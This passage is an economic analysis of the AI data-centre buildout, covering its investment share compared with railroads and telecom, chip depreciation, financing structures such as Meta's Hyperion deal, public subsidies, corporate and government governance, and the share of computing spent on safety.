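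AI spending has also taken the place of other investment. Furman finds that private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and construction of factories, offices and warehouses shrank. The McKinsey Global Institute found that total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP in the three years after ChatGPT launched, while data-centre investment tripled.

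The larger GDP shares are consistent with the 0.3% figure and the 75% import share because they measure total spending relative to the size of the economy. The railroad shares also include imports, since Ulmer's estimates do not subtract the large quantities of British rails that American builders bought in the early 1870s. Subtracting imports from AI spending but not from railroad spending would make AI look much too small.

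### Beside the telecom boom

The closest recent precedent for the AI buildout is the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when American companies laid fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to keep multiplying. The two booms are close enough in time that their statistics are fairly comparable. Telecom investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives an average of 0.8% for 1996–2003.

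AI investment has already passed the peak of the telecom boom. The five hyperscalers' projected worldwide spending for 2026 equals 2.4% of US GDP, or about 1.7% if 70% of it is spent in the US. That is roughly 40% to 100% above the telecom peak. Furman's estimate of 2.5% gives a lead near the top of that range, but it includes ordinary office computers and the equipment that phone companies buy. His estimate of 1.3% above trend is only just ahead of telecom, but this comparison understates AI's lead because the telecom figure includes what phone companies would have spent without a boom.

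Comparing averages is much less reliable, because AI's 3.63%, more than four times the telecom figure, is mostly a forecast. Adding up the yearly shares gives a better comparison. Telecom's average of 0.8% over eight years amounts to 6.4% of one year's GDP. The hyperscalers' worldwide spending from 2024 to 2026 adds up to about 4.7%, and the American part is less. AI spending is taking a larger share of GDP each year than telecom ever did, but its total is still smaller. It would pass telecom's total during 2027 if the companies spent what they plan.

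Aldasoro and colleagues reached a different ranking in January. They put the rise in AI investment at about 1% of GDP, half as large as the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. For the 1990s they counted all spending on information-processing equipment and software, but for AI they counted only data centres and electronics factories, so the AI figure excludes the software and servers that other businesses bought. They also found that the level of total IT investment had already passed its 2000 peak.

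Their bulletin also shows that a boom's size is a poor predictor of the damage when it ends. Commercial property in Japan in the 1980s and mining in Australia in the 2000s were more than five times as large relative to GDP as the AI boom was at the time of the bulletin. Yet of the booms they studied, growth slowed most after the dot-com boom, which was one of the smaller ones. In Furman's simulation, an end to AI building combined with a loss of the stock market gains lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. The model assumes that a bust is roughly the reverse of the boom, only faster.

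## What the AI money buys and who supplies it

About two-thirds of the cost of a new AI campus is computing equipment that its owner will probably replace within several years. In Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, this equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost, and the building and power works make up the rest. Similarly, Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as putting about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to forty years.

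### How long the chips last

If the computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 25, the equipment loses $1.12 billion in value a year and the rest of the campus loses $0.10 billion, or about $1.2 billion in all. A railway that cost the same and lasted 40 years would lose $0.2 billion a year. Keeping the campus running at its original size for those 40 years would take eight sets of computing equipment, which would cost $45 billion at today's prices.

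The value the campus loses each year depends mainly on how long its chips last. It loses $2.0 billion if they last three years and $1.0 billion if they last six. Extending the life of the building and power works from 25 years to 40 would reduce the annual loss by only $0.04 billion.

Companies estimate these lives themselves, and a longer life means higher reported profits. The hyperscalers once commonly wrote servers off over three or four years and now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was moving faster. In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, calls such extensions "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates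 that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Chips seldom wear out, so the case for a short life rests on obsolescence. Nvidia releases a new generation every year, and each does more work for the same electricity. Fortune (2025) quotes one critic, Jarc, who puts the true economic life at one or two years. Advisor Perspectives' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) argues for about three years, because rents for Nvidia's H100 chip fell from nearly $8 an hour in 2024 to below $1 in early 2026. At those rents, a chip in its fourth year still covers its running costs but no longer earns a return on its purchase price.

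Other rental data contradict this. Digital Citizen reports that renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and later approached $3, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes surging prices and customers struggling to find capacity. It is hard to call a chip worthless when it earns more in its fourth year than it did a few months earlier. The critics reply that investors are subsidising the AI companies that rent these chips, so rents could fall quickly if the subsidies stopped.

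Evidence from older chips favours the longer estimates. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business withdrew its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's withdrew the V100 after eight. One American research centre had to replace fewer than 1% of its cards each year. The evidence from resale prices is more mixed. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay listings and found that by March 2026 the A100, released in May 2020, had lost 84% of its value, while the V100, released two years earlier, had lost more than 99%. A six-year depreciation schedule would have written off about 97% of the price of an A100 bought at launch, so its resale value was above its book value.

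Six years therefore looks defensible as an estimate of how long chips stay in use, but it is a weaker guide to how quickly they lose value because, as Zeoli argues, a chip earns most of its money early in its life. Rajgopal (*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, 2026) adds that a chip can keep working and still be a poor investment. Companies do sometimes correct their accounts. When Amazon shortened its estimate, it also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early.

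### Gross and net investment beside the railroads

In Van Nieuwerburgh's averages, gross investment is 3.63% of GDP for AI and 2.24% for the American railroads. Net of depreciation, the railroad average falls to roughly 1.5%.

The table includes an estimate of the same figure for AI, assuming that companies spend the projected $10.3 trillion evenly over the eight years and divide it among chips, buildings and power works in the same proportions as the $8.2 billion campus.

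| Life of computing equipment | Campus loses each year | Net AI investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.9bn | 1.3% |
| 3 years | $2.0bn | 1.4% |
| 5 years | $1.2bn | 1.7% |
| 6 years | $1.0bn | 1.9% |
| 8 years | $0.8bn | 2.2% |

If chips last five years, AI's lead over the railroads shrinks from more than 60% to less than 20%. If they last three years, the lead disappears. The figures leave out the wear on equipment that companies owned before 2025, and including it would lower them all. Spending that rises over the period would raise them, because more of the equipment would be new in 2032.

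The projection also seems to include only the first set of chips at each campus, because it multiplies new capacity by the cost of building it. If companies replaced the chips as they wore out after five years, gross spending would rise to about 4.6% of GDP and net investment to 2.4%. AI would still exceed the railroads on both measures, but it would take twice the railroads' gross spending to add about 1.6 times as much capital.

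Advisor Perspectives estimates that $650 billion of spending by four hyperscalers in 2026 leaves $215 billion of net investment, after depreciation, if chips last three years, and $125 billion if they last two. These estimates are probably too low, because they match a calculation that writes off buildings as fast as chips. Giving buildings and power infrastructure a 25-year life raises the three-year estimate to about $330 billion, which is 1% of GDP and half of gross spending. In 1871, the railroads' net investment was 85% of their gross investment.

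In the passage that Willison quoted, Kedrosky similarly called AI data centres "short-lived, asset-intensive facilities" that need frequent hardware replacement to stay profitable.

Net investment in dollars understates how much computing power the money adds. Advisor Perspectives gives the example of a 50-megawatt data centre that cannot get more electricity. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, replacing every old chip doubles the centre's output, although the owner has mostly replaced existing assets. Net investment is still the better measure of what a boom leaves behind, while gross investment is better for judging how much money the builders must keep raising.

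### Wages, electricity and rent

The usual AI figures leave out operating spending, which the totals for the Manhattan Project and Apollo include. Counting only plant would cut the Manhattan Project's total by about a quarter, and counting only facilities would cut Apollo's by more than nine-tenths. Operating spending on AI is hard to add because few large companies separate AI researchers' pay from other wages.

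Meta (2026) expected total expenses of $162–169 billion for the year, more than its planned capital spending of $135–145 billion. Those expenses include the cost of running Facebook and Instagram. They also include depreciation on chips bought in earlier years, so adding the two sums would count some equipment twice. Meta attributes most of the growth in its expenses to infrastructure, including rented cloud computing and depreciation.

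Electricity is a small part of the cost. A campus that draws 200 megawatts all year uses about 1.75 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $120 million, a tenth of the yearly depreciation. Getting a grid connection can still delay the whole project, since $5.6 billion of chips generate no revenue without power.

Rented computing is a much larger expense for the laboratories that develop AI models. Suppose a cloud company owns the $8.2 billion campus and wants a 10% yearly return on the purchase price. It needs $1.2 billion a year for depreciation, $0.8 billion for its shareholders and lenders, and $0.1 billion for electricity, or roughly $2.2 billion before staff and repairs. A laboratory that rented the campus would record all of this as operating spending, but nearly 40% of it would be the cloud company's return on capital and more than half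 would cover depreciation. If the laboratory bought the campus, it would record $8.2 billion of capital spending and no rent.

Myers West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, given to a Senate committee in June 2026, lists OpenAI's commitments under these contracts as $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to the data-centre company CoreWeave, a total of $610 billion over several years. A total for AI comparable with Apollo's would add researchers' pay and electricity to capital spending but leave out this rent, because capital spending already includes the campuses being rented.

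The AI models that laboratories build with rented computing lose value even faster than the chips do. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by about 96% in a year, mostly because rivals released better ones. They estimate net investment in such models is only 14–24% of gross investment.

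Customers on OpenRouter are unusually quick to switch, so the rate is probably lower for large firms that have built a model into their systems. The market was also growing so fast that a typical leading model still on sale after a year earned about as much on the platform as before. Much of what a laboratory learns from one model also helps it build the next. Zhang and colleagues find that this accumulated capability loses value only a fifth to a sixth as fast as a single model does.

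### Spending against income

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta had revenue of $64.6 billion, operating cash flow of $32.8 billion and capital spending of $34.9 billion, according to the Chinese reporter 王 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Capital spending equalled 54% of revenue and 106% of operating cash flow. Meta's other cash costs were roughly the gap between revenue and operating cash flow, or $31.8 billion. Capital spending therefore made up about 52% of Meta's total outlays, while Apollo never took more than 2.7% of the federal government's.

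Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending. The table gives both for the quarter, although companies differ in how they treat leased equipment.

| Company | Capital spending ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Total | 210.2 | −26.1 |

Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations*, found that the five largest technology companies were already spending more than their operations brought in. Amazon's spending plans explain much of its own shortfall. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results but delivers strong cloud growth*, reports that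 the company expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025.

Some of the quarter's weakness had other causes. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the AI chips it sells. A company can also run short of cash because it is growing, as railways did when they paid for track years before the first train ran. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% over the year and Google's rose 103%, so customers are buying the new capacity. 王 reports that the ratings agency S&P expects six large builders to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Until then, they must draw on savings or raise outside money.

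### Leases, private credit and Hyperion

Outside investors fund the buildout in several ways. Companies sell bonds, and Meta's long-term debt had reached $83.7 billion by June 2026 (Meta, 2026). They also rent buildings that others pay for. The ratings agency Moody's put the hyperscalers' lease commitments at about $970 billion, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Morgan Stanley expects outsiders to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers' extra computing will require over 2025–2028.

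Private credit supplies a growing part of the money. It consists of loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers and usually hold until repayment. Aldasoro and colleagues found that such loans to AI firms had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, about 8% of all private credit. The funds charged AI firms 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate and other borrowers 6.1. Aldasoro and colleagues see a contradiction between these similar margins and share prices, which imply exceptional profits. But the two could be consistent if lenders rely on collateral or a strong tenant and care little about how large the profits become.

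OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, so they could not have borrowed this much on their own. They relied on the hyperscalers' credit by renting computing from them. A lender will make a data centre a twenty-year loan if Microsoft has promised to pay the rent, even if a young AI laboratory will use the machines.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a company can obtain a building without recording the full cost in its accounts. The roughly $30 billion project covers about two gigawatts of capacity. Meta originally owned all of it, then sold 80% to funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, is a special-purpose company, which exists only to own the project and borrow against it. In October 2025 it borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's value. By comparison, Meta's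 own debt at the end of 2025 was 25% of its capital by book value.

Beignet will repay the lenders from Meta's rent. Meta is the only tenant and has agreed to five successive leases of four years each, from 2029 to 2049, when the bonds mature. It can give up part or all of the campus at each renewal. Beignet would then sell what Meta gave up, and if the price was below a minimum set in the contract, Meta would have to pay the difference. For example, if Meta left buildings with a minimum price of $10 billion and they sold for $6 billion, Meta would owe $4 billion.

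This guarantee makes a series of short leases almost as safe for lenders as one long lease. Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Meta's reported debt is lower than its real commitments because, under American accounting rules, it records neither the future leases nor the guarantee as debt, although it will certainly have to pay one or the other.

Beignet pays interest of 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. One percentage point on $27 billion of debt is $270 million a year, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra cost at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta makes up for this cost elsewhere, because investors value it like a software company and might value it less highly if it had a lot of debt and equipment on its books.

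The $30 billion almost certainly excludes most of the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a two-gigawatt campus needs about $26 billion of buildings and power works, plus $56 billion of computing equipment. This fits his finding that outside lenders mostly finance buildings, while the hyperscalers buy most of the equipment with their own money. Lenders therefore hold the longer-lived assets, but a data centre may be worth little if nobody wants to fill it with new chips.

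The people whose savings fund a project often have only an indirect link to it. Myers West points out that the state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have invested in a Blue Owl infrastructure fund that lent money for the Hyperion campus in Louisiana. A retired teacher could therefore have a small stake in Hyperion without ever having bought a technology share.

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans, which cost far more than its profits, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power.

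### What the public pays

Nobody has published a complete total of public support for the buildout, and much of it consists of taxes that governments choose not to collect. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research finding that these exemptions influence where companies build. At an assumed tax rate of 6%, exempting the $5.6 billion of computing equipment on a 200-megawatt campus would save its owner $336 million, and the saving would recur with each new set of chips.

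The exemptions could cost states around $18 billion in sales tax in 2026. This estimate assumes that two-thirds of the roughly $457 billion that four hyperscalers will spend in the United States that year buys computing equipment, and that every state waives a 6% tax on it. The true figure is probably lower, since some equipment goes to states that tax it or have no sales tax.

Federal tax law helps too. In 2025 Congress restored a rule that lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. At a 21% tax rate, a company that buys $5.6 billion of equipment cuts that year's tax by $1.2 billion. It would have received the same deductions over five years anyway, so it gains only by getting them sooner. At 5% interest, that gain is worth about $110 million. Any business can use the rule, so it is hard to count as a subsidy for AI.

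Households and other electricity customers may also bear part of the cost, because a utility can build power lines or power stations mainly for data centres and recover the money through its general rates. Myers West cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale prices near data centres had risen by as much as 267% in five years. That was the largest increase, and it does not measure how much the data centres added, because fuel prices also changed over the period. Wholesale power is also only part of a household bill.

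Direct federal programmes have been small beside private spending. Myers West lists a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft, and $1 billion for AI in the 2025 tax and spending law. These sums equal about 0.3% of four hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026, and the loan should be repaid. By comparison, federal loans to the Pacific railroads equalled about 15% of railroad spending in a single peak year. The Energy Department has also identified 16 federal sites where companies could build data centres.

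In August 2025 the government also agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but mostly not yet paid. Unlike an ordinary grant, the stake lets taxpayers gain if Intel's shares rise. But it also gives the government a reason to favour Intel over its rivals when it buys chips or writes rules.

### The argument over a federal backstop

A backstop is a government promise to cover lenders' losses if a borrower cannot pay. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea in November 2025 and then backed away from it, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). A backstop would protect a laboratory's lenders as Meta's guarantee protects Hyperion's, but taxpayers would bear the risk instead of Meta.

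Supporters can argue that a federal guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing. Lenders charge more when chips may lose their value before the borrower repays the loan, and a guarantee would protect them from most of that risk. If it lowered the interest rate by one percentage point, a $27 billion project would save $270 million a year, and the government would pay nothing unless the borrower defaulted. In her revised statement, Friar said national strength required both business and government to play their part. The railroad loans are somewhat encouraging because the companies repaid them nearly in full.

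Opponents object that shareholders would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. A guarantee also gives lenders less reason to check whether a project makes sense. Myers West argues that the existing loans, land and funding are the beginnings of a bailout, and she urges Congress to investigate them. Epoch AI's finding further weakens the case for a guarantee, because public money would mostly make borrowing cheaper for projects that private lenders would fund anyway. But Anthropic may be an unusually attractive borrower, and the finding may not hold for weaker laboratories or in a financial crisis.

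Refusing a formal guarantee would not fully protect the public. Myers West cites an estimate that a crash in AI shares could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. With losses on that scale, Congress would face strong pressure to rescue companies or their lenders and have little time to negotiate terms.

Brookings would accept public support only if the companies gave everyone access to their computing on fair and equal terms. It cites farmers who depended on a single publicly aided railroad. Shipping grain a short distance from their town could cost twice as much as shipping the same weight farther on a route with competing lines.

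## Who can steer the AI buildout, and what is spent on its safety

No federal body approves data centres the way Parliament approved railway lines in the 1840s. Yet in June 2026 an American export restriction led one company to switch off its two newest models for every customer, and officials have reportedly asked several laboratories to pause a line of research. Spending on safety is harder to track, and the clearest figure is one company's estimate for one week in July.

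### Boards, founders and suppliers

Boards and controlling shareholders decide how much to build, and at some of the largest companies outside investors cannot outvote the founders. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's two founders together have slightly more than half of the votes there. Amazon and Microsoft have a single class of voting shares, so their shareholders could in principle replace the board.

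Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a more elaborate structure in its *Form S-1* (2026), the application to sell its shares to the public. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share, which has 50.1% of the votes on other matters and no claim on profits. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9%.

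The founders' share also elects every director the trust does not choose (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). New share issues cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. It disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google own a class of shares with almost no votes.

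Investors lost a board seat in the change. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, preferred shareholders could elect one of the seven directors, common shareholders two and the trust four. The trust had filled only three of its seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The trust's directors could in principle reject a data-centre contract or dismiss the chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees, who have a limited vote of their own, sided with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. There seems to be no public case of the trust overruling management, so its power is untested.

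Public shareholders can still sell their shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts could call Anthropic slow and too cautious if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first, even if Anthropic had good reasons to wait. If shareholders then sold, the falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares. This pressure favours faster development, much as railway shareholders in the 1840s mostly asked for more lines.

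Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors and potential lenders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers to finance the rent and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the $20 billion of further financing it had conditionally offered. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale alongside it. With the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it already had, it would have $248 billion, less than a third of its roughly $800 billion of computing commitments. The rest must come from customers, lenders or new investors, any of whom could refuse.

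### When a lender says no

Lenders are becoming more important as the companies borrow more. Myers West reports that large technology companies issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025 and Morgan Stanley expected AI debt worldwide to exceed $500 billion in 2026. The two figures cover different borrowers, so the actual increase may be smaller than they suggest. Much of the new lending is private credit. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in May 2026 that this market lacks transparency, so outsiders may not know what conditions the lenders have set.

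One investor's refusal to fund a project has little effect while others are willing to take the same deal. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, the firm behind Meta's Hyperion financing, would not fund a $10 billion data centre that Oracle planned in Michigan to serve OpenAI. Oracle replied that the developer had chosen a different partner and that the project was on schedule. In 1873, by contrast, lenders stopped American railroad building because so many withdrew at once.

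### Federal agencies, export rules and the courts

The federal government's longest dispute with an AI company began over the terms for selling Anthropic's models to the military. Anthropic would not allow their use for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

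Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the dispute was still in court eight months after the President's order.

An export rule had a much faster effect. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic then disabled them for all customers. The company wanted to be sure of complying, and a business that sells access over the internet may struggle to prove which of its users are foreign. Anthropic restored the models after the restrictions ended. The department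 had used a power over foreign trade and in effect temporarily stopped an American company from serving these models to Americans, but it did not stop anyone from building a data centre.

Export rules on chips affect the buildout more directly, because they determine which countries can build with the best American-designed chips. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

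The administration asked AI companies to pause work on mathematical problems that could help to break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on these problems. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused the work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the arrangement in some ways to "a secret regulatory regime". interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong, highlighted its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some leading models.

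Anthropic and OpenAI responded publicly on 5 December 2026 with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They may have complied with part of the request, but outsiders can't tell how much, and the reports name no law that would have required them to agree.

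The AI laws published so far mostly require disclosure. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws but argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role.

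Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments use access to chips to steer the AI buildout. Companies would have to notify the government before a very large training run, and later submit a risk assessment. Regulators might eventually approve each run in advance, audit how data centres used their chips and decide whether a company could release the finished model. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to collect enough chips for a very large training run.

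Belfield thinks this could work because few firms make the necessary parts. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled item in the nuclear trade has between six and 59 manufacturers. The case would weaken if companies found ways to train leading models on fewer chips, or on chips spread across many sites. The American rules that Belfield wanted to extend are also gone, because they rested on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

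### Towns, states and the grid

Data centres need a site and a power connection, and local and state governments control both. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, but classed only $18 billion of this as blocked.

Even a clear refusal may only change a project's design. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large campus called Project Blue, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The site was outside the city limits, so Tucson could withhold its water but not the land or the power, and the developer carried on without the city. It switched to a cooling system that needs much less water, and state regulators approved its electricity contract that December. Google similarly switched to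 air cooling in Chile, though under pressure from a court.

Residents can also win in court on procedural grounds. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning of about 2,100 acres in Prince William County, where developers planned one of the world's largest groups of data centres, because the county had not given proper notice of a public hearing. The developers appealed. A ruling like this can delay developers for years, but the county can still hold the hearing again and approve the same plan.

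Some places have paused data-centre construction. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's drinking-water wells. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium that December. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The area a pause covers matters more than its length, because a developer turned away by one town may move to the next.

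States can also attach conditions to electricity supply. Data centres are still being built in Texas, but a 2025 law requires new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut their supply first in an emergency. The law would cover the 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's calculations, whose owner would have to buy backup power or accept interruptions.

### The government as a customer

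The US government was the main buyer of integrated circuits when Apollo began, which gave it great influence over chipmakers. It is now a minor buyer of AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, equivalent to $67 billion a year. If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $200 million in one year, that would have been 0.3% of the company's annualized revenue.

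Civilian agencies paid even less at first. In August 2025 the federal purchasing agency arranged for them to use ChatGPT and Claude for a year at $1 per agency. The government spends more on cloud computing. A Pentagon contract shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle allows up to $9 billion of spending by 2028. That is less than $2 billion a year, or about 0.2% of the $730 billion that the four largest builders plan to invest in 2026. These sums leave out classified work and purchases through other contractors, so the true share is higher. But it would have to be many times higher to matter to the companies' finances.

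The dispute over the Pentagon's terms tested this leverage. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, months after the President told agencies to stop buying from it. The company is more worried about its other customers. Nolan reports that it warned investors the dispute could lead those customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. The government's opinion of a company may therefore matter more to that company than government purchases do.

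Anthropic's refusal also had limited effect, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately and the military still had a supplier. A laboratory cannot keep AI out of a programme by withholding its own models unless its rivals refuse too.

### What companies have reported

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI developers to coordinate a slowdown. Days later the company published three measurements that could help outsiders monitor a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

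The third gives the best available figure for safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). EconoTimes puts the share for research that AI systems drove themselves at about 12%.

A single week is a small sample. One large training run can use so much computing that the safety share falls, even if the safety teams' work has not changed. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, though it promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor such figures.

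OpenAI had made a much larger promise three years earlier, in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

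Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to computing it had secured by mid-2023. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year. At that rate, a fifth of 2023 spending equals 0.7% of 2026 spending.

Figures on safety staff are also scarce and mostly come from outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 remained. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research.

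### One safety sum over three bases

Converting Anthropic's 6% into dollars requires an assumption about how much of its computing goes to research. You estimates the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research took 60% of this, or $6 billion, and serving customers took the rest, safety work would have used 6% of the research share, or about $360 million of computing in the quarter. The table divides that sum by three different bases.

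| Base, third quarter of 2026 | Size ($bn) | Safety computing as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing | 6.0 | 6% |
| Anthropic's research spending | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Four hyperscalers' capital spending | 210.2 | 0.2% |

Research spending includes salaries as well as computing. SAN reports that Anthropic had been spending almost all of its revenue on research and expected that share to fall to 65%, the figure used in the second row. The true share for the quarter cannot have been much higher, because Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11%, which left about $15 billion for all its costs.

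The third row is unfair to Anthropic because it compares one laboratory's safety work with spending that serves thousands of customers. A fairer comparison assumes that every leading laboratory divides its computing as Anthropic does. Epoch AI estimated that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they used half, devoted 60% of that to research and 6% of the research computing to safety, safety research would take 1.8% of the world's AI computing, and its equipment would take the same share of capital spending. OpenAI, Google and the others may devote a smaller or larger part of their research to safety than Anthropic does.

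Two of the rows depend on the assumed share of Anthropic's computing that goes to research. If that share were only 40%, the safety sum would fall to $240 million and the second row to 2.2%. The first row would stay at 6%.

The sum also leaves out some real safety costs. As an illustration, 300 safety researchers at Anthropic paid $1 million a year each would add $75 million a quarter and raise the second row to 4%. The sum probably also omits the filters that check customers' requests for dangerous uses, since they run when customers use the model and not during research. Anthropic reported that the first such filters it published, in 2025, added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer a request, and that a later version added about 1%. If they were applied to the other $4 billion of computing, the first version would cost almost $1 billion a quarter and the later one about $40 million,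 so using the later one would make the safety share look much smaller without making anybody less safe.

### Public and charitable money

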